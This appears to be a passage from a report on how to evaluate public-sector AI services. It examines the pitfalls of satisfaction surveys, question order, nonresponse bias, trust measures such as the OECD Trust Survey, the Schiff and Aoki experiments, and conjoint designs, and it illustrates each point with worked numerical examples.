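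Subtraction also tends to make measurement less reliable. If two scales are equally variable, each has a reliability of 0.8 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the reliability of the difference is only (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. *A Reassessment of the Reliability of Difference Scores* argues that critics of scales such as SERVQUAL have overstated the problem, and gives an example in which reliability was reasonably good. But Edwards's other objections would apply even to a perfectly reliable difference.

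Researchers can avoid the algebraic problem by asking people directly whether the service was better or worse than they expected. The answers will not match *P* − *E* exactly, so a statistical model can estimate all three effects. Edwards also objects to this approach, because the question makes respondents do the subtraction themselves and merges two ideas into one answer. He reanalysed a study in which people rated 13 aspects of their jobs, giving what they had, what they wanted and how far apart the two were. If people had subtracted, the first two ratings would have explained nearly all the variation in the third, but the median explained was 28%. A direct question therefore solves the algebraic problem only because people are answering something other than "what is *P* − *E*?", possibly how they feel about the service in general.

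Edwards prefers to treat *E* and *P* as separate variables and test whether the pattern a theory predicts appears. When the theory predicts a curve, the model also includes their squares and their product. If only the gap mattered, for example, the slopes for *E* and *P* would be equal and opposite, so slopes of −0.5 and 1 would not fit.

### What happens when researchers change expectations

Experiments address another weakness of surveys, that people bring their general opinion of government to every question. In Van Ryzin's *Citizen expectations and government performance*, about 1,000 members of an online panel read a statement by a made-up official that encouraged either high or low expectations. They then saw photographs of cleaner or dirtier streets from New York City's street cleanliness scorecard. Both the statement and the photographs were assigned at random.

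The statements changed what people said they expected, but only the photographs had a significant effect on satisfaction. Van Ryzin suggests that expectations and perceived performance go together in ordinary surveys because both reflect a person's attitude to public services. Someone who thinks well of the city expects clean streets, sees clean streets and reports being satisfied. When he used only the differences in expectations caused by the randomly assigned statements, the correlation disappeared.

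FORRT's *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2022 replication of this experiment and three attempts from 2017, two of which reproduced the original result. In the third, people saw the expectation statement after the performance, and they seem to have used it to reinterpret what they had already seen. An agency that opens its survey with "most applicants wait eight weeks" may therefore be changing the answers.

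These experiments don't rule out disconfirmation. Raising expectations by one point changes satisfaction by *b* − *d*, so the effect would also be zero if higher expectations made people view the service more kindly and this exactly offset their disappointment. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to combine the random statements with a good direct measure of disconfirmation. The experiments do suggest that the invented helpline would gain less from lowering expectations than the formula predicts, at least when performance is as easy to see as litter.

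### The order of the questions

Researchers study the effects of question order with split-ballot experiments, randomly giving people different versions of the same survey. Van de Walle and Van Ryzin (2011), in *The order of questions in a survey on citizen satisfaction*, found that the order changed how satisfied Americans said they were with particular local services and overall. It also changed which services appeared to drive overall satisfaction, which is worrying for a council that uses such a survey to decide what to improve.

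In that study, people were less satisfied with local government overall if they had rated specific services first. Thau, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Question order bias revisited*, found the opposite in Denmark when they surveyed 460 people whose organisations had received grants from a national social services agency. These people were more satisfied overall when the specific questions came first, even though they were professionals with recent and often extensive experience of the agency, who might be expected to have firm opinions. Thau and colleagues think the difference may come from what the questions covered. The Danish questions were about parts of one service, so people may have carried their ratings over to the whole, whereas the American questions were about separate services, which people may have contrasted with the government in general.

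A large embezzlement scandal hit the Danish agency during the survey, but the order of the questions still affected satisfaction scores more than the scandal did. An agency that introduces a chatbot and redesigns its survey in the same month could easily mistake the effect of the new survey for the effect of the chatbot. Keeping the questions in a fixed order, as the American federal survey does, makes an agency's results easier to compare over time, but it doesn't show which order measures satisfaction more accurately.

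### Clean streets and correct answers

Evidence is mixed on how closely satisfaction follows objective performance. Van Ryzin concluded from the street photographs that satisfaction may follow performance more directly than earlier surveys had suggested. But *Priming and context effects in citizen satisfaction surveys* cites several studies of cognitive bias that cast doubt on the connection, as well as the effects of question order and of what a survey has just made people think about.

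These findings may differ because people can observe some kinds of performance more easily than others. Anyone can see litter or tell that a website has crashed. But people who ask whether they qualify for a benefit usually cannot tell whether the answer is right, as in the earlier chatbot example, so their ratings are likely to measure speed, clarity and courtesy much better than accuracy.

### Can a fluent wrong answer raise satisfaction?

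Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested something very close to this. They showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges in which an AI system gave correct or false answers on general topics such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the false answers given the correct ones as input, which kept the topic and format similar. Depending on the group, the system never, occasionally or often refused to answer, with or without an explanation.

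People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They had some sense that the false answers were false, since they rated them as less accurate, but they still preferred them to an honest refusal.

The second comparison is the dangerous one for an agency choosing a chatbot. Suppose two chatbots both answer 80% of questions correctly. For the other 20%, one gives a wrong answer and the other says it cannot answer. If people give correct answers an 8, wrong answers a 6 and refusals a 4, the first chatbot averages 7.6 and the second 7.2. An agency that chose by satisfaction would pick the chatbot that answers one question in five wrongly. Amsterdam's tests counted it as a strength when a model said it could not answer, but a satisfaction survey would probably penalise it.

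Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Even with explanations, people who saw occasional refusals were slightly less satisfied on average than people who saw none. Refusals also did not lead people to regard the system's other answers as more accurate. People with a strong desire for definite answers rated systems that refused worse overall, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

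The participants in this study did not need a benefit or risk losing money, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Real claimants might be angrier to discover an error, but they would usually discover it weeks after rating the chat. They may also be worse at detecting errors, since the rules on housing support are more obscure than most general knowledge.

A survey can allow for this delay. In the questionnaire from *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rate their impression of a chatbot, how far they trust it and how accurate they think its reply is. They then learn whether the reply was correct and rate their impression and trust again. An agency could do the same by surveying some users after the chat and again once a caseworker had checked the advice. The difference between the two ratings would show how much the first depended on people not knowing whether the advice was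 correct.

Other studies with weaker designs fit the same pattern. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a few evaluators compared chatbots' replies to a question about refunds for coach travel. All of them were satisfied with a long reply that was vague about reimbursement, though they marked another down for failing to get concrete details from the coach company's website. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer themselves.

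Wording alone can also affect satisfaction. Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, showed 220 citizens and 214 civil servants in China imagined exchanges, such as complaints and policy inquiries, in which AI had reworded the messages. Citizens found the reworded government replies clearer and more polite, and reported more satisfaction and trust. Clearer replies are a real improvement, but no one in the study applied for anything, so the gain in satisfaction did not depend on whether the government solved a problem. Polite wording might well raise satisfaction with a wrongful refusal in the same way.

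### Who answers, and who never gets the chance

Suppose 10,000 people use a service and 60% of them are satisfied. A survey gets answers from 10% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones.

| | Users | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 6,000 | 600 |
| Dissatisfied | 4,000 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 760 |

The agency reports that 600 of 760 people, or 79%, are satisfied. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points, so the figure looks precise, but it is off by 19 points. Surveying ten times as many users in the same way would shrink the margin of error but not the 19-point error.

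If *s* is the true share of satisfied users, *r* their response rate and *q* the response rate of the dissatisfied, the reported share is *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*). The bias can go either way. If 60% of users are satisfied, and 10% of them reply but only 4% of the dissatisfied do, the agency reports 79% satisfaction. With those response rates swapped, it reports 37.5%. Changes in response rates can also distort trends. If the response rate of the dissatisfied rose from 4% to 6% in the first case, reported satisfaction would fall from 79% to 71%, although nobody's opinion had changed.

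*Citizen Expectations and Satisfaction in a Young Democracy* points out that a sample that overrepresents supporters of the politicians in office will not give an accurate estimate of the population's satisfaction.

A survey at the end of a chat also misses people who give up before it ends. If another 2,500 people abandoned the invented service halfway, and only one in ten of them would have said they were satisfied, satisfaction among everyone who tried it would be 50%. A redesign that drove away more struggling users could raise the score, because those who remained would be the ones who found the service easy.

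Other people never start using a service. Zhang and Nie cite research showing that digital tools led some groups to contact government more often while others remained less likely to do so. Even good satisfaction studies tend to leave such people out. The Danish experiment, for example, surveyed organisations that had received grants, so it missed applicants the agency had turned down. To find non-users, an agency has to start from a list of people who might need the service, such as a population register or the records of another benefit, and contact a random sample by post, by phone or in person.

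The survey question may also be too narrow. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, DiSalvo and colleagues, 2025) combined official survey data with 16 interviews about a chatbot for 311, the non-emergency line in many American cities. The study found that the design favoured completing each person's task efficiently and neglected the wider community. A rating after each chat has the same limitation. It could record that someone found it easy to report a broken street light, but not that the city repairs lights faster in some districts than in others.

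### The Indonesian study of AI-enabled services

Rulandari, Silalahi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding effectiveness and efficiency in AI-enabled public services*, surveyed 457 citizens and 429 government employees in Indonesia over eight months. They invited people who had used AI-enabled services or tools to fill in an online form distributed through government networks, social media and public service mailing lists. Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale.

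The method was fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome instead of estimating each condition's separate effect. It first converts ratings into degrees of membership in a group such as "satisfied citizens". In this study, a rating of 6 meant full membership, 4 meant halfway and 2 meant none. The software then sorts people by the combination of conditions they report. A combination has high consistency if the people who fit it nearly always have the outcome, and high coverage if it accounts for much of the outcome.

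Rulandari and colleagues reported two combinations associated with citizen satisfaction and two associated with dissatisfaction. "Human-AI collaboration" here means a respondent's view of how well people and AI work together in the service.

| Outcome | Combination | Respondents closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Accuracy, transparency, trust and human-AI collaboration | 463 |
| Satisfied | Accuracy, perceived value and human-AI collaboration, without transparency | 2 |
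| Dissatisfied | No accuracy, trust, perceived value or human-AI collaboration | 10 |
| Dissatisfied | Accuracy, perceived value and human-AI collaboration, without transparency or trust | 1 |

The last column matters most. It comes from the study's table of combinations, which sorts 475 citizens, 461 of whom (97%) reported every condition at once. It is hard to tell from the data which conditions matter when nearly everybody finds the service accurate, transparent, trustworthy and valuable, and is satisfied with it. The finding that people can be satisfied without transparency rests on two respondents, and one of them is also the only respondent behind the last row of dissatisfaction.

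The reporting also contains errors. The total of 475 is larger than the stated sample of 457. The text presents transparency as part of both routes to satisfaction, but the results table marks it as absent from one. According to the text, all the scales passed the 0.70 threshold for Cronbach's alpha, but four of the six citizen scales were below it. Perceived value reached only 0.37, perhaps because its items covered time saved, justified spending and continued use, which do not necessarily go together.

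The scales for satisfaction, trust and perceived value also overlap. Rulandari and colleagues measured satisfaction partly by asking about trust in the service and the benefits people received, and then used trust and perceived value to explain satisfaction. Some of the association therefore comes from the overlap between the questions.

Among employees, satisfaction was associated with effective operations and human-AI collaboration, combined with either accessible services or good use of resources. These results come from a test on half the sample, and again most respondents reported all the conditions.

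A better-run survey would still have been cross-sectional, questioning people only once. It could not have shown whether transparency makes people satisfied, whether satisfied people assume that a service is transparent, or whether confidence in government produces both answers. It also could not have shown how satisfied the same people were before the AI was introduced. Rulandari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow changes over time and that self-reported answers may be biased. *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction* surveyed 654 people in Hong Kong in four waves and found that their attitudes were fairly stable and that expectations played some part in them. Repeated surveys like this allow researchers to compare people's answers with their earlier ones, although something else may have changed in the meantime.

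### Checking the score against records

Agencies already hold records that can contradict a satisfaction score, and these cover people who ignored the survey.

| Record | What to count | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | Share of people who start an application and finish it | People who gave up before the survey appeared | Some stop because they have correctly learned that they do not qualify |
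| Repeat contact | Share who return about the same matter within two weeks | Answers that sounded clear but settled nothing | People who lose hope do not come back, and others switch to a channel that the agency does not link |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 cases, and the share the agency upholds | Serious failures that an average hides | An easier complaints form raises the number |
| Appeals | Share of decisions that people appeal, and the share that change | Wrong decisions | Many people do not know that they can appeal, or cannot face it |
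| Wrongful refusals | Share of refused people whom a second official finds entitled | Errors that the person affected never noticed | The check takes staff time, and the second official can also be wrong |

Successful appeals can greatly undercount wrongful refusals. Suppose an agency refuses 5,000 applications, and 200 people appeal, of whom 100 win. By that count, 2% of refusals were wrong. Experienced staff then review a random 300 of the 5,000 refusals and find that 27 of the applicants were entitled. That is 9%, which suggests about 450 wrongful refusals overall, with a margin of error from roughly 290 to 610. On that estimate, appeals would have uncovered fewer than a quarter of the mistakes. Appeals are still worth monitoring because they provide evidence without a commissioned study, and in Michigan the growing backlog was itself a warning.

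For a chatbot, the most useful check may be whether people rate right answers higher than wrong ones. Staff take a random sample of rated conversations, decide whether each answer was right without seeing the rating, and compare average satisfaction for right and wrong answers. If right answers averaged 4.5 and wrong answers 4.4, the agency could learn almost nothing about accuracy from the score. If the averages were 4.5 and 2.5, a fall in satisfaction would be a reasonable early warning of errors.

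Records can also help correct part of the bias in who replies. In the invented survey that reported 79%, suppose 590 of the 760 people who replied had completed their applications, and 550 of those were satisfied. Of the 170 who had not, 50 were satisfied. According to the agency's records, 65% of all users completed an application, compared with 78% of those who replied. If the agency weights the two groups to match its records, the estimate is 0.65 × 93% + 0.35 × 29%, or about 71%. That is closer to the true 60% but still too high, because satisfied people were also more likely to reply within each group. To correct the rest, the agency would have to phone a random sample of the people who didn't reply and persuade most of them to answer.

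## How are trust in public AI and the values behind it measured?

Satisfaction ratings assess a service someone has just used, whereas trust is a willingness to rely on a service in the future, so researchers can measure trust even among people who have never used the service. This is useful to an agency about to introduce AI, but it also means many answers reflect news reports and people's general opinion of the government.

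### Trust in what?

A user of the invented housing chatbot might trust its answers, the benefits agency behind it, the government as a whole, or any combination of these. She may doubt the chatbot but expect the agency to fix the problem if it misleads her. Or she may think the software is reliable but the ministers are not. A survey of her opinions can't show whether any of them deserves her trust.

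People seem to distinguish trust in technology from trust in government. Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, gave Estonians descriptions of government chatbots and asked whether they would use them. Respondents' intention to use the chatbots was associated with trust in technology and expected usefulness, but not with trust in government. Dan, Kalliokoski and Shahzad (2024), in *Trust in Public Sector AI*, cite a compatible result from Wang, Teo and Janssen, who found no significant relationship between the effective use of AI and trust in government.

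Researchers do not always measure the trust they write about. Dan and colleagues studied AuroraAI, a Finnish programme that ran from 2020 to 2022 and was meant to recommend services suited to each person's circumstances. They interviewed ethics experts, analysts and others who had worked on the programme or knew it well. Researchers can learn from such interviews what insiders thought would earn trust, but not whether any citizen trusted the programme.

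The wording of a question can also change what people think they are judging. When the OECD surveyed trust in Japan in 2021, many people gave neutral answers or none. For the 2025 survey, it replaced a term meaning "central government" with one closer to "the state's administrative bodies". The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that trust in Japan's national government rose by 22 percentage points between the two surveys. Part of that rise may have come from people thinking of officials instead of politicians.

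### Scales for trust in an agency

A single question about trust doesn't show why people trust an agency. In 2017, Grimmelikhuijsen and Knies published a scale that separately measures whether people believe a public body is competent, is benevolent (cares about citizens' interests) and has integrity (is honest). People rate, for example, whether their municipality is expert, carries out its duty very well, acts in the interest of citizens and will do its best to help those who need it. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* adapts several of these statements to a federal government and adds one, drawn from qualitative research, about whether the government's decisions support citizens' autonomy.

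The separate beliefs matter for AI because a new system can raise some and lower others. Suppose claimants rate an agency from 1 to 5 before and after it automates its decisions. Competence rises from 3 to 4.5, benevolence falls from 4 to 3, and integrity falls from 4 to 3.5. The average is 3.67 both times. An agency that reported only the average would miss that people now find it more capable and less caring.

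These statements suit an organisation better than software. It makes sense to ask whether a benefits office cares about claimants, but a chatbot has no intentions, so questions about it should cover whether its answers are accurate and whether someone would act on them. The scale also measures how trustworthy people think an agency is, and a person may rate it as competent and honest yet still refuse to give it her bank records.

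### The OECD Trust Survey

The OECD runs the largest regular survey of this kind, and its latest wave covered 33 member countries and five candidates for membership. Most of the fieldwork took place between September and November 2025. It was mainly online and used quotas to make each sample resemble the adult population. People rated their trust in each institution from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted 6 or more as high or moderately high trust. By that measure, 40% of people in member countries trusted their national government, 45% the national civil service, 46% their local government and 63% the police.

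The 2025 wave also included a new question about AI. People rated how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives these shares for a rating of 6 or more:

| Expectation | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
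| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The most common result was confidence in none of the six, at 35% of people. Only 22% were confident in five or six.

This question measures people's expectations, not the performance of any system they have used. Half of the respondents had only a general idea of what AI is, and another 8% were unfamiliar with the term. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. The OECD warns against treating the answers as fully informed, stable attitudes.

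People who trusted their government were more confident about its use of AI, but this pattern did not hold across countries. In Norway and Iceland, well over half of the population trusted the national government, yet more than 40% had low confidence in its use of AI. A country's general trust score is therefore a poor substitute for asking people about their government's use of AI.

Across individuals, the strongest predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. The OECD treats this as evidence that good governance can build support for AI. But the question about regulation gives AI as its example, so some of the link probably comes from people expressing the same opinion in both answers.

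### What people do

Measuring behaviour can reveal reliance that a questionnaire misses. An agency can count how many people ask for a human, check the chatbot's answer elsewhere, share the data it requests, or act on its advice. BIT, a British behavioural research organisation, ran an online experiment with the charity Nesta in which just over 5,000 adults used government webpages, to see whether and how they used AI chatbots. This design at least lets researchers observe people using a service instead of asking them to predict whether they would.

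The share of users who choose a human over a chatbot depends heavily on what the human option is like. If 30% choose a human when one is available at once, and 12% do when the wait is 20 minutes, the lower figure doesn't mean that they trust the chatbot more. Some people also want a human because their case is complicated or they are upset. To learn something about trust, an agency could randomly vary the wait it offers, or compare how often people leave the chatbot after right and wrong answers.

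Citizens' actions can also differ from their opinions because they often have no alternative. Someone who distrusts an online tax form will still use it if the law requires her to file and the tax office has closed its counter. High usage is therefore weak evidence of trust in a public service, though it might be reasonable evidence of trust in a shop.

### The Schiff experiment

In June 2019, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson tested which kind of failure would do most damage to trust, which surveys and usage figures don't show. Their study, *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (2021), involved 1,460 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

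Each person read one of eight short texts, assigned at random in a 2 × 4 design. Four texts described a local child welfare department that used an algorithm to predict a child's risk of abuse or neglect. The other four described a court that used one to predict whether a detainee would miss trial, to help decide whom to release without bail. In each setting, one text described a biased algorithm, one described an algorithm that was not transparent to the officials relying on it, one described a loss of human responsiveness, and one mentioned no failure. Between 176 and 190 people read each text. Real systems inspired both settings, including a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the wording followed news coverage.

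People then rated how they felt about the government using the algorithm, how far they trusted its decisions, and what it would do to the quality of services. All three scales ran from −10 to 10. Schiff and colleagues estimated the effects with this model:

*outcome* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *bias* + *β*₂ × *lack of transparency* + *β*₃ × *lack of responsiveness* + *controls* + *error*

Each failure variable is 1 for people who read about that failure and 0 for everyone else, so each *β* after the constant is the average difference from the group that read about no failure. The controls are nine background characteristics, such as age, income and political affiliation.

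| Failure | Feelings | Trust in the algorithm's decisions | Expected service quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

All of these effects are statistically significant at the 5% level except the last two in the bottom row. The largest, the effect of bias on expected quality, is about a third of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but leaves a lot of overlap between the groups.

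Fairness ranks first, transparency second and human responsiveness third in every column of the table, but the differences between them are less certain than this order suggests. The significance tests compare each failure only with no failure, not with the other failures. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that bias lowered trust significantly more than a lack of human responsiveness did. The gaps between bias and lack of transparency (0.50 points) and between lack of transparency and lack of responsiveness (0.42 points) could each easily be due to chance, so transparency's place in the middle is not firmly established.

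The results did not support two of the researchers' predictions: that failures would matter more when the system judged children than when it judged detainees, and that conservatives would care less than liberals about failures in the courts. Conservatives felt more favourable towards the algorithms than liberals did in almost every condition, but the failures lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts. Splitting the sample left fewer people in each comparison, so the experiment could have missed modest differences.

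Schiff and colleagues also found that people reacted to failures even when they did not expect the system to affect them much. This supports the idea that fairness and transparency are public values, which people want for everyone, and not only private preferences. But a public value failure in Bozeman's sense depends on whether any institution upholds the value, so a lower rating alone does not establish one. The experiment measured how strongly people react when they are told that a value has been neglected.

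In real life, usually nobody tells them. A parent whom an algorithm has scored unfairly may not know that the algorithm exists, and her trust will not fall until a journalist or auditor finds the problem. The participants also did not risk losing a child or their liberty. If they resembled other Mechanical Turk samples, they were younger, more liberal and more likely to be male than Americans in general. They answered more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

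The ranking also depends on how serious each described failure was. A slight bias might bother people less than a complete absence of human contact, but each person read about only one failure, which was either present or absent. No text described a human deciding without an algorithm, because Schiff and colleagues took the adoption of AI as given. The trust question was about the algorithm's decisions, so the 1.33-point loss of trust is in the algorithm, not in the agency or the government.

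*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) fills some of these gaps with an experiment on tax administration, welfare approval and bail that includes a human comparison and measures trust in government itself. Some participants read only about the benefits of AI, while others also read that the state could become dependent on it, or that people might be unable to fully challenge the AI's decisions. Comparing these groups shows how much a warning changes the attitudes of people who already know the benefits.

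### Aoki's chatbot experiment

Schiff and colleagues described failures. In an online experiment in Japan, published in 2020, Aoki instead varied a chatbot's purpose and the government's reasons for introducing it. She measured initial trust, meaning trust in the chatbot's answers before anyone had used it.

People trusted the chatbot's answers moderately less when it was to deal with parental support than when it was to explain how to separate household waste. Trust rose slightly when the government said the chatbot was meant to benefit citizens directly, such as through quicker replies or answers of uniform quality. Aoki thought explaining such purposes might still be worthwhile because it costs little.

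Aoki's finding about subject matter is compatible with the lack of a clear difference between child welfare and the courts in the American experiment. Aoki compared how much people trusted a chatbot in different roles, while Schiff and colleagues compared how far trust fell after a failure. People could trust a waste chatbot more than a parenting one and still lose the same amount of trust on learning that either was biased. *Support for AI in Public Administration*, by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, also found people in Britain and Japan relatively open to AI in routine administrative work.

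Trust in the chatbot went up when the government changed only what it announced about the chatbot's purpose. This makes trust awkward to use as a measure of quality.

### Making people choose

Choice experiments, also called conjoint experiments, require people to make trade-offs between values such as fairness, accuracy and human contact. When people rate these values separately, they can say that they want all of them. In a choice experiment, each person chooses several times between two options whose features the researcher has varied at random. The researcher then estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose an option.

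In an invented example, people choose between systems for deciding benefit claims. Suppose the value they place on a system is:

*V* = 0.05*a* + 0.5*h* − 0.1*c* − 0.08*g*

Here *a* is the percentage of correct decisions, *h* is 1 if a human reviews each decision and 0 otherwise, *c* is the cost per case in dollars, and *g* is the gap in error rates between two groups of claimants, in percentage points.

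| System | Correct decisions | Human review | Cost | Gap between groups | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | No | $4 | 5 points | 3.80 |
| B | 86% | Yes | $6 | 2 points | 4.04 |

In a standard model, the share of people choosing A is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*V*_B − *V*_A)), which is 44%. Dividing one coefficient in the formula for *V* by another gives the trade-off between them. Human review is worth 10 percentage points of accuracy (0.5 / 0.05), and narrowing the gap between groups by one point is worth 1.6 points of accuracy. The vignettes in the Schiff experiment cannot produce such figures because they contain no amounts. Some evaluators want to use such trade-offs as weights when measures conflict.

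The trade-offs can be misleading if people misunderstand the features. Someone may choose human review because she assumes that a human will catch mistakes, even though the table already shows how many decisions are correct. The formula would then count the value she places on accuracy as value placed on human review. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction* (2026) examines whether job applicants want safeguards for their own sake or only because they correct errors.

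Averages can also make a minority with strong preferences look like a majority. Suppose 40% of people always choose the option with a human, while the other 60% slightly prefer a chatbot but often choose by price, and pick the human option 45% of the time. The human option would then account for 67% of all choices, although most people prefer the chatbot. Researchers should therefore also report how preferences differ between people.

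*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public governance to company self-regulation, though the strength of these preferences varied by country. The experiment compared ways of governing AI, so the results provide little evidence of how much longer claimants would wait for a fairer decision. *Citizen preferences and government chatbot social characteristics* (2023) is more directly about a public service. It used a discrete choice experiment to compare how much different social characteristics of a government chatbot matter.

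People in these studies judged public AI by more than convenience. Americans lowered their ratings most sharply when an algorithm was biased, and people in seven countries generally put safety before innovation. In the OECD results, only about a third of people expect government AI to be fair, while more expect it to improve services or cut costs. An agency that advertises only speed therefore leaves people's greater doubts about fairness unaddressed.

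The evidence on human involvement is harder to interpret. Losing human responsiveness had the weakest effects in the Schiff experiment, but the experiment's text on this was about contact with a person, which is a different safeguard from having an official who can overturn a decision. Someone who is happy never to speak to a clerk may still want one to check a fraud accusation.

### Does higher trust mean a better system?

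People who support a governing party tend to trust public institutions more. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) found that 54% of people who had voted for a governing party, or would have, trusted the national government, compared with 28% of everyone else. Trust in the civil service, which is supposed to be neutral, was 15 percentage points higher among supporters of the governing parties, up from a gap of 10 points in 2021. If an election raised the share of people who support the governing parties by 10 points, and the new supporters were as trusting as the existing ones, trust in the civil service would rise by 1.5 points even if officials did nothing differently.

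Large swings in trust also happen faster than services usually change. Between 2023 and 2025, trust in the national government rose from 36% to 59% in Iceland and fell from 34% to 22% in France. The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of people there trusted the federal government in spring 2026. The figure was 33% a year earlier, according to *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026).

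In Greece, trust in the national government fell from 32% to 24% between 2023 and 2025, while satisfaction with administrative services was stable and the share of recent users satisfied with service speed and staff competence rose by four points. An evaluator who judged Greece's digital services by trust in government would have concluded that they were failing. The OECD suggests that trust may lag behind improvements, particularly after a long crisis.

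Even when a service affects trust, a national survey will rarely detect it. In the OECD's statistical model, greater satisfaction with administrative services was associated with a 5.4-percentage-point higher chance of trusting the civil service. If an AI system made one adult in 20 that much more satisfied, and the whole link were causal, trust in the civil service would rise by 0.27 percentage points. Treating the whole link as causal is generous, because people who trust officials may also rate their services more highly. A random survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the government would need to survey roughly 530,000 people before and another 530,000 after.

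If the agency surveyed only the people who had become more satisfied, the expected change would be the full 5.4 points, and about 1,300 people per survey would be enough to detect it. Asking users about the system and the agency itself makes much more sense than waiting for a national trust figure to move. This solves the sample-size problem, but it doesn't show that the users' judgments are correct.

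Misplaced trust is common enough to matter. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was, and their answers got worse when it was wrong. BIT reports that when Britain's Government Digital Service tested a chatbot for the government's website, people liked the experience, but the agency still had trouble ensuring accurate answers. People would have been better off trusting New York's MyCity chatbot less, because it gave employers illegal advice about tips and reportedly told landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. According to Gordon, the city had taken it down by September 2026.

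Distrust can also be well founded. In the OECD survey, 40% of people who felt they might face discrimination had no confidence in any of the six outcomes of government AI. The same report describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background. If a government persuaded such families to trust a system without correcting it, their trust scores would rise even though they would be in more danger.

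Trust still matters. The OECD argues that trusted governments can carry out reforms more easily and need less enforcement, and someone who distrusts a benefits agency may never claim money she is owed. These are good reasons to want people to trust a system that works, but trust alone is not a reason to prefer one system over another.

### Comparing trust with performance

Evaluators need separate evidence about the system to know whether people's trust is justified. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) proposes conditions that an auditor can check, mostly without asking for anyone's opinion. The auditor would check whether the agency can trace each decision to its data and legal basis, and whether the person affected can understand the decision and appeal against it. The auditor would also check whether the agency measures the system's effects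 on people and responds when something changes, and whether there is independent oversight.

Andrews's example of failure is Robodebt, an automated scheme in which the Australian government demanded repayments from people who had received benefits. It led to a settlement worth about 1.2 billion Australian dollars, and the government agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 debts. An auditor could have found the problem by trying to trace those debts to a legal basis, whatever the public thought of the scheme.

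Andrews also recommends that systems making decisions about people follow explicit rules, or that agencies at least test them against such rules, because the same facts then always lead to the same result. Michigan's MiDAS followed fixed rules and still produced tens of thousands of wrongful accusations, so the rules themselves also have to be right. This is why Andrews wants agencies to check them against the legislation. Even a complete set of safeguards shows only that an agency could find and correct mistakes, so the evaluator still has to count the mistakes.

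If the agency counts the system's mistakes, it can see whether people rely on the system when it is right and hold back when it is wrong. Suppose the housing chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 850 are right. The agency tests one version that presents every answer the same way and another that warns users when an answer is uncertain.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people act on | 765 of 850 (90%) | 680 of 850 (80%) |
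| Wrong answers that people act on | 135 of 150 (90%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| All answers that people act on | 900 (90%) | 725 (72.5%) |

By the usual measure, people trust the version of the chatbot without warnings more. But with that version they follow right and wrong answers equally often, so their trust doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is correct. With warnings, they are 50 percentage points more likely to follow a right answer than a wrong one, and 90 fewer people act on bad advice.

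The warnings also increase the number of people who ignore a right answer from 85 to 170. If everyone who doesn't act on an answer phones the agency, at $10 a call, and acting on a wrong answer costs a person $300, the total cost is $41,500 without warnings and $16,250 with them. If wrong answers cost people much less, the warnings might not be worth the extra calls. The agency therefore needs to know how often each kind of mistake happens and what happens afterward.

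The same comparison works for groups of people. If a system makes twice as many mistakes for claimants who write in a second language, and those claimants trust it less, their lower trust is a reason to fix the system. If they trust it less even though it serves them as well as anyone else, the agency may be communicating poorly, or they may remember how the agency treated them before.

This approach needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which some public decisions lack. A caseworker can check whether a family qualified for housing support, but if a court detains someone before trial, nobody can observe whether they would have returned for trial if released. People also disagree about what counts as fair treatment. In such cases, an evaluator can still ask whether people know how the system works and what its safeguards are, and whether learning the facts changes how much they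 trust it.

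## How can a change in outcomes be traced to the AI system?

To tell whether the public is better off with a chatbot, an evaluator needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the chatbot. Counting the chatbot's mistakes only shows how well it works.

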